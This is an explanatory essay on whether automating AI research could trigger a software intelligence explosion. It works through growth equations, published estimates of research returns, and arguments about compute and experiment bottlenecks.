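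Amodei was optimistic about biology. He estimated that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, arguably drives more than half of the field's progress, and he thought such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a defence system in bacteria, but they took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes, even though they already had the information they needed. Amodei also noted that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, and he took this as a sign of skill. It may partly reflect the good laboratories and generous funding that tend to follow a first success.

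Dario Amodei imagined millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. But in a footnote he predicted that AI's contribution to building better AI would matter less than people imagine, because returns to intelligence diminish. A participant in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, complained that Amodei seemed to assume AI would be only a bit smarter than the best humans for five to ten years, without arguing that progress would stop there.

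Amodei's emphasis has changed since then. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the feedback loop in AI development had already started, and that AI might be only one to two years from building its next generation without human help. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he was calling for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. None of this contradicts his list. Someone can expect rapid progress in AI and still expect medical progress to be limited by how fast cells grow, which hasn't increased since 2024.

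### A discovery that takes thirty months

Suppose a discovery needs 6 months of thought and then a 24-month experiment, 30 months in all. An AI that thinks ten times as fast needs only 0.6 months for the thought, but the experiment still takes 24, so the total falls by 18%, to 24.6 months. An AI that thinks a thousand times as fast needs 24.006 months in total, which is only about 18 days less and an example of diminishing returns to intelligence.

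A better mind offers more than speed. Most research includes failures, and a scientist with better judgement may avoid some of them. Suppose the human team would have run three failed experiments before the one that worked, and each of the four needed 6 months of thought and then 24 months to run. The discovery would take the team ten years.

| Who does the research | Experiments run | Months of thought | Months of testing | Total months | Speed-up |
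|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 4 | 24 | 96 | 120 | 1 |
| AI that thinks ten times as fast | 4 | 2.4 | 96 | 98.4 | 1.2 |
| The same AI, avoiding two failures | 2 | 1.2 | 48 | 49.2 | 2.4 |
| The same AI, avoiding all three | 1 | 0.6 | 24 | 24.6 | 4.9 |

Fast thinking alone again saves 18%. Fast thinking with perfect judgement makes the discovery almost five times as fast, even though no experiment is shorter. If the AI also found a reliable 6-month test to replace the 24-month one, it would finish the whole project in 6.6 months, about 18 times as fast as the human team.

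How many failures an AI can avoid depends on why they happened. Sometimes the evidence against an experiment was already in the literature, and someone who had read everything would not have run it. In other cases, the team learned what to try next from the failure itself and could not have learned it by reading. An AI could then run several experiments at once, provided it had thought of them all beforehand and somebody paid for a set of equipment for each.

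The example also describes only one discovery. A laboratory with a hundred AI scientists and enough equipment could run a hundred two-year projects at once. Patients would still wait about two years for the first result, but many more would follow. The rate of discovery would not keep rising, though, unless the results made the scientists better.

### When the discoveries are about AI

Nobody can copy a Nobel laureate or redesign her brain, and her work usually has nothing to do with how brains learn. AI research produces the next AI researcher, so it involves feedback from the start that the comparison with a laureate leaves out. We don't yet know how strong that feedback is.

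The waiting is also different, because AI experiments run on computers rather than on patients. Suppose a researcher spends nine days working out and coding a change to a training method, then one day testing it on a small model. An AI that thinks and codes ten times as fast would cut the total from ten days to 1.9. That saves 81% of the time, compared with 18% in the laboratory.

Real experiments can be quicker than that. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a regular test in which Claude receives code that trains a small model and has to make the code run faster by repeatedly rewriting and timing it. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast on average. However, the test's goal and measure of success were fixed in advance, and research often has neither.

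Anthropic also says that "eureka" moments rarely advance AI. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind current leading models, come years apart, and in between people make models larger, see what breaks and fix it. If so, AI research may need a laureate's brilliance less than patient, competent work, which a company can already give to many copies of a model. The same observation also helps the sceptics, because even a brilliant system would have to wait for chips. Anthropic says that large-scale progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a company can run and how quickly it gets the results.

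The laureate model would hold in AI research itself only if tests were slow and the gains from each round of improvement were also small or shrank quickly. The gains could be this limited if most of the remaining improvements made models cheaper to run but no better at research, and the extra copies a company could then afford mostly repeated one another's ideas. They could also be limited if small experiments predicted the behavior of large models so poorly that only a full training run could show whether an idea worked, and even excellent judgement could not predict which runs would fail.

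Anthropic also considers that more computing power and data might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. AI would then do nearly all the routine work but still depend on people to choose the direction, until somebody found a new approach. The company thinks such a stall is unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept improving. But its main measure of research judgement compares choices of the next step within a working session, whereas a laureate's reputation usually rests on having chosen the right problem years before anyone could tell it was right.

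## When does self-improvement speed up, and when does it slow down?

In a software loop, each improvement enlarges the AI workforce but also makes the next idea harder to find, and progress speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson show this with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A single AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the first six and four researchers need four and a half months for the next 18, so each doubling takes longer than the last. If the second doubling instead takes three papers and the third takes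 four and a half, the three doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month. Progress speeds up when each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before, and slows down when it takes more than twice as many.

### An equation for research progress

In 1995, the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research raises the productivity of a whole economy. Economists have since applied it to particular technologies, including chips, crops and medicines, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho explain in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). For AI software, it reads:

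dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is how much useful work the software gets out of a given set of chips, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster progress gets when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. Economists usually expect λ to be below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.74 times as fast.

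The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

Each time A doubles, the growth rate a fixed staff can achieve falls by a factor of 2^β. If β is 0, ideas get no harder to find and A grows exponentially. If β is 1, the growth rate halves with every doubling, so the staff adds the same amount to A each year and growth is linear.

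As long as people do the research, L depends on how many researchers society trains and hires. If β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers cannot keep A growing at a steady percentage rate. If their number grows steadily, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast as L. Economists call this a semi-endogenous growth model because research inside the model causes the growth, but the long-run growth rate depends on workforce growth, which the model does not explain.

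The returns to software research, r, equal λ/β. If r is 2, software efficiency doubles twice each time cumulative research effort doubles.

### When the software does the research

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Research labour then equals C × A, where C is the computing power that runs the AI researchers. Doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of researchers those chips can run. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

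growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

With the stock of chips fixed, only A changes on the right-hand side. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and progress accelerates. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. Since r = λ/β, the loop accelerates when r is above 1.

The table shows three cases in which λ is 0.8 and the first doubling takes 12 months. Only β differs.

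| λ − β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | 2nd doubling (months) | 3rd | 6th | 11th | Years for the first ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 1.33 | 0.87 | 10.4 | 9.1 | 6 | 3 | 5.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| −0.2 | 0.8 | 1.15 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 24 | 48 | 20.2 |

In the top row, each doubling of the workforce makes research 1.74 times as fast, but harder ideas slow it down by a factor of 1.52, so each doubling happens 1.15 times as fast as the one before. Ten doublings make the software 1,024 times as efficient, and they take less than a third as long in the top row as in the bottom row. But the time taken by the second doubling differs by only a few weeks across the three cases, so it would be hard to tell early on which one was happening.

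If the pattern in the top row continued without limit, A would reach infinity after 7.7 years. Real growth would stop sooner, depending on how long each loop takes and how much room for improvement remains.

A loop that slows down can still produce a lot of progress if it starts fast. Forethought gives an example in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes only a month, because full automation has added a huge AI workforce. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software efficiency rises about thirtyfold in ten months.

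### Harder ideas do not settle the matter

Most of the evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They compared progress with the number of researchers in various industries, products and firms, and found falling research productivity everywhere they looked. Thorstad's figures for chips come from their work. Conversable Economist (2020), an economics blog, quotes their estimate that the productivity of chip research fell by 7% a year, and describes a similar pattern in farming, where growth in crop yields slowed even as the number of researchers rose.

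This suggests that β is above zero, but it doesn't show whether r is below 1. In chips, the best-known case of ideas getting harder to find, the number of researchers needed for each doubling of density rose by about 7% a year. Density meanwhile doubled about every two years, which is roughly 35% a year with continuous compounding. Dividing 35 by 7 gives an r of about 5, far above the threshold of 1. This did not cause an explosion because better chips did not turn into more chip researchers, and the threshold matters only when the thing being improved also does the research.

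Davidson had earlier estimated an r of about 7 for computing hardware in general and about 5 for AI chips, though Forethought warns that both may be too high. He also measured research by spending, which covers both equipment and labour. Chan and colleagues point out that r is lower when only labour grows, as it would in a software intelligence explosion.

The American economy as a whole is at the other extreme. From 1948 to 2014, its productivity grew 1.41% a year while research effort grew 5.15% a year. Bloom and colleagues estimate r at about 0.32, assuming λ is 1. If AI software behaved like that, each doubling would take more than four times as long as the one before, and the feedback loop would fade almost at once.

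Erdil and colleagues reanalysed this economy-wide data and found it to be much weaker evidence than it looks. Research effort and productivity rose together so closely that 67 years of data were worth about three independent observations for separating λ from β. They could not rule out that the measured research effort had no effect on productivity. Neither figure for r is a good guide to AI software, because r is 0.3 for one thing and 5 for another.

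### What we know about r for software

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for five kinds of software. SAT solvers, in the fourth row, are programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once.

| Software | Central estimate of r | Likely range (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess program | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
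| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (optimisation within fixed limits) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. The exception is chess, which has the best data. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of Stockfish's efficiency and daily counts of the tests its developers ran. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research, a common shortcut, gives 2.4 for Stockfish, almost three times the careful estimate.

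For each of the other four, they had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They measured research effort by counting the people who had published on the subject, so the answer depends on which papers are counted as part of that subject.

None of the five is a language model, but *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a value of 1.25 from this work as its default. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the evidence inconclusive but considers explosive growth plausible enough to prepare for.

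Forethought gives the most weight to computer vision, because it is the closest of the five to current AI, and adds a rough figure for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm for large problems improved by 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. That gives an r of about 4, which Eth and Davidson advise readers to treat with great caution. They then raise their estimate, perhaps twofold, for improvements made after the main training run, which multiply the gains from better training, and perhaps twofold again for new abilities that efficiency figures don't measure. Their best guess is 1 to 4.

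Finally, they cut the range to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical data come from a period when computing power was growing quickly. New hardware may have made some of the software discoveries possible. Researchers may also have found the easiest improvements at each new scale of computing, and with a fixed stock of chips there would be no new scales. These adjustments are only guesses, though reasonable ones, and they affect the final range more than any of the measurements do.

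The two ends of that range lead to very different outcomes. Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a month. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and it takes 15 months to make the software 16 times as efficient. If r is 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, and the modelled efficiency becomes infinite after about three and a half months. Eth and Davidson conclude that a software intelligence explosion is "at least decently likely" if AI automates all of AI research and nobody intervenes, but their own range is equally compatible with progress that slows down.

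They also admit that the number of researchers is a crude measure of research effort, since it ignores how good the researchers are, and that the equation may be wrong for AI, because much of its support comes from cost trends in other industries, such as shipbuilding and solar panels. They add that r cannot stay above 1 forever, so an explosion is more likely if full automation arrives while the software still has plenty of room to improve.

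Chan and colleagues use newer estimates of r for three areas of AI research, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9. Two of the three likely ranges include values below 1. Their projection that the pace of progress will rise tenfold within about 17 months also depends on λ, because r determines whether progress accelerates but not how quickly. They use a λ of 1.40, which means that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating each other's work. If r stays the same, the tenfold rise takes about 23 months with a λ of 1 and about 44 months with a λ of 0.5.

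### Is the loop strong enough yet?

The condition that r is above 1 applies only once AI does all the research. Suppose AI supplies half of the research labour and people supply the rest. A 1% software improvement then increases the total workforce by only 0.5%, so r would have to be above 2 for progress to keep accelerating.

Nine economists worked out a more general condition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in human staff or computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. They divide the loop into links: better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Acceleration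 sustains itself if:

r × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

In the simpler model, doubling efficiency doubles the workforce, so the last two effects multiply to exactly 1 and the condition reduces to r > 1. The longer version can describe a loop that exists but is still too weak, and it includes the quantities companies would have to measure to find out whether that is the case.

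Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score per model. They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each been growing about threefold a year. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score, so each extra point would have to increase research effort by about 15% for the loop to sustain itself.

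The best available figure is lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, while 15% per point would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough, though it seems to be getting stronger.

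They think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, which would make the real shortfall larger. Research also needs computing power, so a fourfold gain in engineers' work produces a smaller gain in research as a whole. However, the threshold depends on an older figure for algorithmic progress, threefold a year. Chan and colleagues use one that works out at a little over sixfold. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, r would be about 1.7 and the threshold would fall to about 9% per point, the same as the estimate. If research effort has also been growing faster recently, r would be lower than 1.7. A single better measurement could therefore change the conclusion that the loop is too weak.

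Two of the economists wrote in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, that these numbers are "very loose" and a first draft. They are least sure how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models become more capable. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Bottlenecks could also produce short bursts of rapid progress. If AI makes one stage of training much more efficient but cannot improve another, progress is rapid for a while, then stalls until AI can help with the second stage. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and less with designing new neural networks.

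They also discuss an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human researchers fell much more slowly. If this is typical, λ is lower for AI labour than for human labour, and estimates based on human researchers are too optimistic. But the experiment covered only one kind of task, and newer systems may do better.

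All of this also assumes that extra thinking can make up for a fixed supply of computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested that assumption in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using two versions of an economic model, and got conflicting results.

### Efficiency is not intelligence

In the basic model, A measures how many AI researchers a given set of chips can run, not how good they are. AI companies improve their software in both ways. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly did the same work as GPT-3.5 at a lower cost, while GPT-4 could do things that GPT-3.5 could not.

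Forethought deals with this by converting quality into quantity. A new ability counts as a doubling of A if it adds as much useful thinking as doubling the number of copies would. This makes the mathematics work, but nobody knows how to do the conversion in practice. Researchers measure efficiency instead because it is easier. They choose a level of performance and track how much less computing power it takes to reach it each year. By one such measure, the computing power needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. The computing power that trained one such model in 2019 could now train about 700, but none of them could fix a failed training run.

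The existing estimates of r also measure the wrong kind of efficiency for this purpose. They mostly describe how much computing power it takes to *train* a model, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on how much it takes to *run* one. A company can use more efficient training to build a better model, but that does not directly let it run more copies. Chan and colleagues assume the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, but acknowledge this may be wrong.

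The model could be wrong in either direction. A very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one brilliant one, in which case a gain in quality is worth more than the model assumes. But software can also become much more efficient to run without getting better at the hardest parts of research, in which case the extra copies this allows are worth less than the model assumes.

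Some abilities could also improve faster than others. Cunningham and colleagues note that the loop needs only the abilities that help to improve algorithms. Those could improve at an accelerating rate while others, such as skill at running a business, improved slowly. If a verbally superintelligent system had weaker abilities outside language and symbols, they would not stop the loop unless AI research required those abilities.

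Surpassing the best humans would not be enough to make the loop accelerate, either. Suppose a new system does ten times as much useful research as its predecessor on the same chips. With λ at 0.8, progress immediately becomes about six times as fast. But λ and β haven't changed, so if each doubling took 15% longer than the last before, it still will. To turn slowing progress into an explosion, the system would have to change λ or β. It might lower β by finding promising ideas that people would never have thought of, or raise λ by dividing the work among its copies so well that they rarely repeated each other.

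## Is AI research limited by experiments and computing power rather than by intelligence?

The simplest equation for research progress has the number of researchers as its only input, with no term for experiments. Under this equation, a company that ran a thousand times as many researchers would progress faster even if it had no chips left to test their ideas. In real AI research, researchers have to test ideas by training models, which takes chips, and thinking harder does not produce more chips.

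Experiments already use most of the computing power for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments rather than final training runs. Experiments here include all training that did not directly produce a public model. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar.

Tom Davidson sets out the sceptic's case as an exchange in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The sceptic says that people learn what works in machine learning by trying it, so beyond some point adding more AI researchers to code experiments makes no difference. A believer answers that once those researchers had got as much as possible out of every experiment, progress would at least continue at the fast pace it had reached. The sceptic replies that ideas get harder to find, so each discovery would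 need more experiments than the last, and with a fixed stock of chips progress would slow down again.

### Substitutes and complements

The sceptic is right if thinking and computing power are complements, meaning that each is of little use without the other. For example, a taxi company with ten cars gains almost nothing from a hundredth driver. Inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, as when a farmer controls weeds with either labourers or herbicide. In AI research, thinking can partly substitute for computing power, because a researcher who works out in advance that an idea will fail saves the computing power needed to test it. But the two are also partly complements, because a team that can test only five ideas gains little from having a hundred good ones.

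The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily computing and researchers can replace each other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company that wants the same research at the lowest cost will use σ% more computing per researcher. If σ is zero, the company needs the two in fixed proportions. They are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

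Economists often combine two inputs with a formula in which σ stays the same however much of each there is. They call it the constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, production function:

F = [α × K^ρ + (1−α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is the computing power for experiments, L is research labour, and F is the effective research effort they produce together. F replaces L in the equation for research progress. The weight α (alpha) sets how much computing matters relative to labour. The exponent ρ (rho) is related to σ by σ = 1/(1−ρ), and a negative ρ means the inputs are complements.

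If K and L both start at 1 and have equal weights, F also starts at 1. If ρ is −0.2, σ is about 0.83. As labour grows without limit while the chips stay the same, L^−0.2 shrinks towards zero and F approaches 0.5^(1/−0.2) = 0.5^−5 = 32. Research can never go more than 32 times as fast as at the start, no matter how many AI researchers the company adds.

If ρ is −0.4, the ceiling is only 0.5^−2.5, or about 5.7. A ρ of −0.4 is close to a published estimate for labour and machinery in American manufacturing, which researchers at Epoch AI had used to argue that a software explosion might end early.

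As ρ approaches zero, the formula turns into a simpler one, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

F = K^α × L^(1−α)

In a Cobb-Douglas model, adding labour can raise research effort without limit, even if computing power stays fixed. With equal weights on labour and computing power, 100 times the labour gives 10 times the research effort, and a million times the labour gives 1,000 times. The table shows how many times faster research would go with more labour and the same chips, before allowing for duplicated work or for ideas getting harder to find.

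| Labour multiplied by | ρ = −1 (σ = 0.5) | ρ = −0.4 (σ = 0.71) | ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | ρ = −0.1 (σ = 0.91) | Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 20 | 66 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 | no ceiling |

A small change in ρ changes the ceiling enormously but the first row very little. Davidson thinks ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and says the exact value within that range hardly matters while AI labour is ten to a thousand times the human contribution. That is fair at ten times, but at a thousand times, research is already three times as fast with ρ = 0 (Cobb-Douglas) as with ρ = −0.2.

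He also treats α as less important than ρ and sets it at a half, but the ceiling depends heavily on this choice. If a company minimises its costs, an input's weight at the starting point equals its share of spending, a rule that Cunningham and colleagues use in their model. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If the remaining two-thirds is all computing power for research, α is two-thirds, and the ceiling falls from 32 to 7.6 for a ρ of −0.2 and from 5.7 to 2.8 for a ρ of −0.4.

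### Computing power weakens the loop even without a ceiling

In a Cobb-Douglas model where labour has a weight of one-third, doubling the AI workforce raises research effort by only 26%, and it takes three doublings of the workforce to double the effort. In the basic model, the loop accelerates when r, the returns to software research, is above 1. With labour weighted at one-third, r must be above 3, because each doubling of software efficiency still doubles the number of AI researchers but produces only a third of a doubling in research effort.

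Allowing for computing power in this way cuts the effective returns to about a third. The central estimates of r that Chan and colleagues use, between 1.2 and 1.9, would fall to between 0.4 and 0.6. Only one of their three likely ranges would still extend above 1, and only slightly. On these figures, AI progress would probably slow even after AI did all the research, although no hard limit would stop it.

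Whitfill and Wu work out what an explosion would require at each level of σ. If σ is above 1, the original condition that r must be above 1 still holds. If σ is exactly 1, r must be above 1 divided by labour's weight, which is 3 in this example. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, a fixed staff of human researchers could set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

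### Two estimates of the same number

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how AI companies responded to changing prices. Their 27 yearly observations cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Over that time, computing became much cheaper relative to wages. A company that minimises its costs should respond by using more computing per employee, and the size of its response gives an estimate of σ.

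The baseline model has two inputs, labour and raw computing power. Its estimate of σ is 2.58, meaning that for every 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing, the companies used about 2.6% more computing per employee. That would make labour and computing good substitutes, with no ceiling on how much extra labour could achieve.

But researchers may learn little about a large model from experiments on one a thousand times smaller. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second economic model, in which the inputs are labour and the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest training run. They estimated σ at −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments rises with them.

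The two answers differ because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Companies devoted a growing share of their spending to computing power. If the relevant price is that of a calculation, they were spending a larger share on computing power as it got cheaper, as they would if it could substitute for employees. But training runs grew so fast that a single large experiment became more expensive relative to an employee. If the relevant price is that of an experiment, companies were spending a larger share on something that was getting more expensive, presumably because they could not do without it.

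Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis without the 2024 data, with only the years since 2020, and with DeepMind alone, and the two models gave conflicting results each time. But when they calculated the price of computing differently, the baseline estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1, although they describe the result as qualitatively similar. With equal weights, an estimate of 0.89 would imply a ceiling of about 325.

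The data are also rough. The staff numbers include everyone at a company, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and websites where employees report their pay. The figures for research computing are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had a press report that research computing was a third of training computing at one company in one year, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. The estimate of 90% for experiments suggests a very different ratio, although the categories may not match. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the result if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

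This shortcut is a particular problem for the second model. If research computing is always a third of training computing, the number of large experiments never changes, and the same training figures appear on both sides of the equation that Whitfill and Wu fit to the data. The estimate of σ then depends only on how staff numbers varied with relative prices, after controlling for the size of training runs. An estimate near zero may mean only that companies hired people as their models grew and paid little attention to the price of chips.

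There is still an argument for taking the second model seriously. If raw computing power were the right input, adding the size of the training runs to the calculation should not have changed the estimate, but it changed it enormously. Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the models, and in later work with Cunningham they call the findings inconclusive.

Other models assume an answer. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), by Whitfill and two colleagues, treats experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, which rules out a software explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) focuses on AI labour and leaves a full account of compute to future research, though it notes that compute could limit progress.

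According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Chips that run AI programmers cannot run experiments at the same time, so OpenAI would have had little reason to shift them to coding if extra labour were nearly useless without extra experiments. But the share may have been tiny to begin with, and the first AI programmers could be very useful even if adding a million more would help little.

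### Getting more out of the same chips

Davidson's most important reply is that more efficient algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips. If efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many experiments, as long as the models it tests are no more capable than before. It can also run twice as many AI researchers. When both inputs double, so does research effort, whatever the value of σ. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1, the same condition as in the model without computing power. The ceiling of 32 applied only because one input stayed fixed while the other grew.

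This depends on how large the experiments have to be. Suppose researchers can learn about their best model only from experiments close to it in size. Better algorithms then improve the model a full training run produces, but an informative test still takes the same fraction of the company's chips, so the company cannot run more tests. This is why Chan and colleagues think the limited data count against a software explosion if the computing power needed for useful experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs.

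Davidson doubts that experiments need to be so large. He also argues that if progress depended on near-frontier experiments, it should have slowed down over the past ten years, but it didn't. In that time, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run far fewer of these experiments than it once could. This is a good argument if the progress came from new discoveries and not simply from training larger models.

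A verbally superintelligent system could help most by learning more from small tests. Whitfill and Wu's second model includes a number, x, for how far researchers can scale down an experiment and still trust the result. A company with as much computing power for research as for its largest training run can do one full-size test, or 1,000 tests a thousandth of the size if they teach it the same thing. Whitfill and Wu assume that x is constant. If a system raised x from 10 to 1,000 by getting better at predicting large runs from small ones, the company could do a hundred times as many useful tests on the same chips.

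That would be an extraordinary achievement, but it would happen only once. To keep up the acceleration, the useful experiments would have to keep shrinking, and eventually they would be too small to contain the relevant information. Even the most careful reading of the logs from a model with a few thousand parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) cannot reveal how a large model behaves when it reasons for an hour.

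Other ways to save computing power do not require such predictions. AI researchers could stop failing experiments sooner, design each experiment to answer several questions, and make all of the training code more efficient. Some improvements, such as better tools for an existing model, need few large experiments. Davidson objects to the CES formula partly because it implies that the scarcest input limits progress. He thinks AI research is more like a choice of routes, only one of which has to be open. If there are several routes, the relevant value of ρ is that of the route that makes the best use of abundant labour.

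He also argues that figures from manufacturing are weak evidence about AI research. The manufacturing studies usually covered changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas an explosion would involve changes of many thousandfold. They counted workers without allowing for workers becoming cleverer or faster. They also mostly covered the short run, and over longer periods companies find new ways of working that suit whatever they have most of, which pushes ρ closer to zero. Fast-thinking AI researchers might make that adjustment in weeks rather than the decades a factory might need.

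Davidson mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how fast progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. This is relevant to verbal superintelligence because it suggests that better judgement could speed up progress a great deal even with the same chips. But it is a guess by eight people about a situation that none of them has seen.

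Davidson argues that labour could in principle completely replace computing power, because AI researchers could do all the calculations of a neural network in their heads. He admits that nobody could do this in practice. The argument is weaker than he makes it sound, because AI researchers themselves run on chips, and working through the arithmetic in words would use far more chips than running the experiment.

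He rejects most of the economic estimates because he finds their ceilings implausibly low. A ceiling below 10 means that trillions of perfect researchers could not speed up AI software tenfold. He doubts this after talking to AI researchers about what abundant labour could do. His doubt is an intuition rather than a measurement, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could accept the low ceiling.

Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%, despite these bottlenecks. He defines it as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year without new hardware. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by software efficiency, so the whole increase would have to come from software. If software efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues assume, an increase that large would take a little over six years at the current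 pace. To happen within a year, software progress would have to average about six times that pace, which is possible with a ceiling of 32 but not with one of 5.7.

### Innovations that pay off only at large scale

Besides needing chips to find improvements, a company may need more chips to benefit from them. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that the usual models of a software explosion leave this out. In these models, an improvement multiplies the efficiency of every training run by the same amount, but some improvements greatly help large runs while doing little for small ones.

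The best evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made the training of language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which improvements were responsible, Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from a small model and measured how much more computing it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements had less than a twofold effect. The gains also overlapped, so the combined gain was 7.9 times rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate effects. Even with generous allowances for improvements they had not tested, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

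Gundlach and colleagues then compared an older network design, the LSTM, with the Transformer at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They extended this trend to the amount of computing typical of notable models in 2023 and estimated that switching to the Transformer improved computing efficiency about 352-fold. A new rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more training data improved it another 3.7-fold at that scale.

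Together, the algorithms could explain a 3,360-fold gain, or nearly 12 doublings. The switch to the Transformer and the new rule for dividing the budget accounted for more than 10 of them. At a very small scale, the algorithms' total gain might have been only about twentyfold, which is less than hardware ordinarily improves in a decade. So a large part of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of discoveries may have come from spending more on a few of them.

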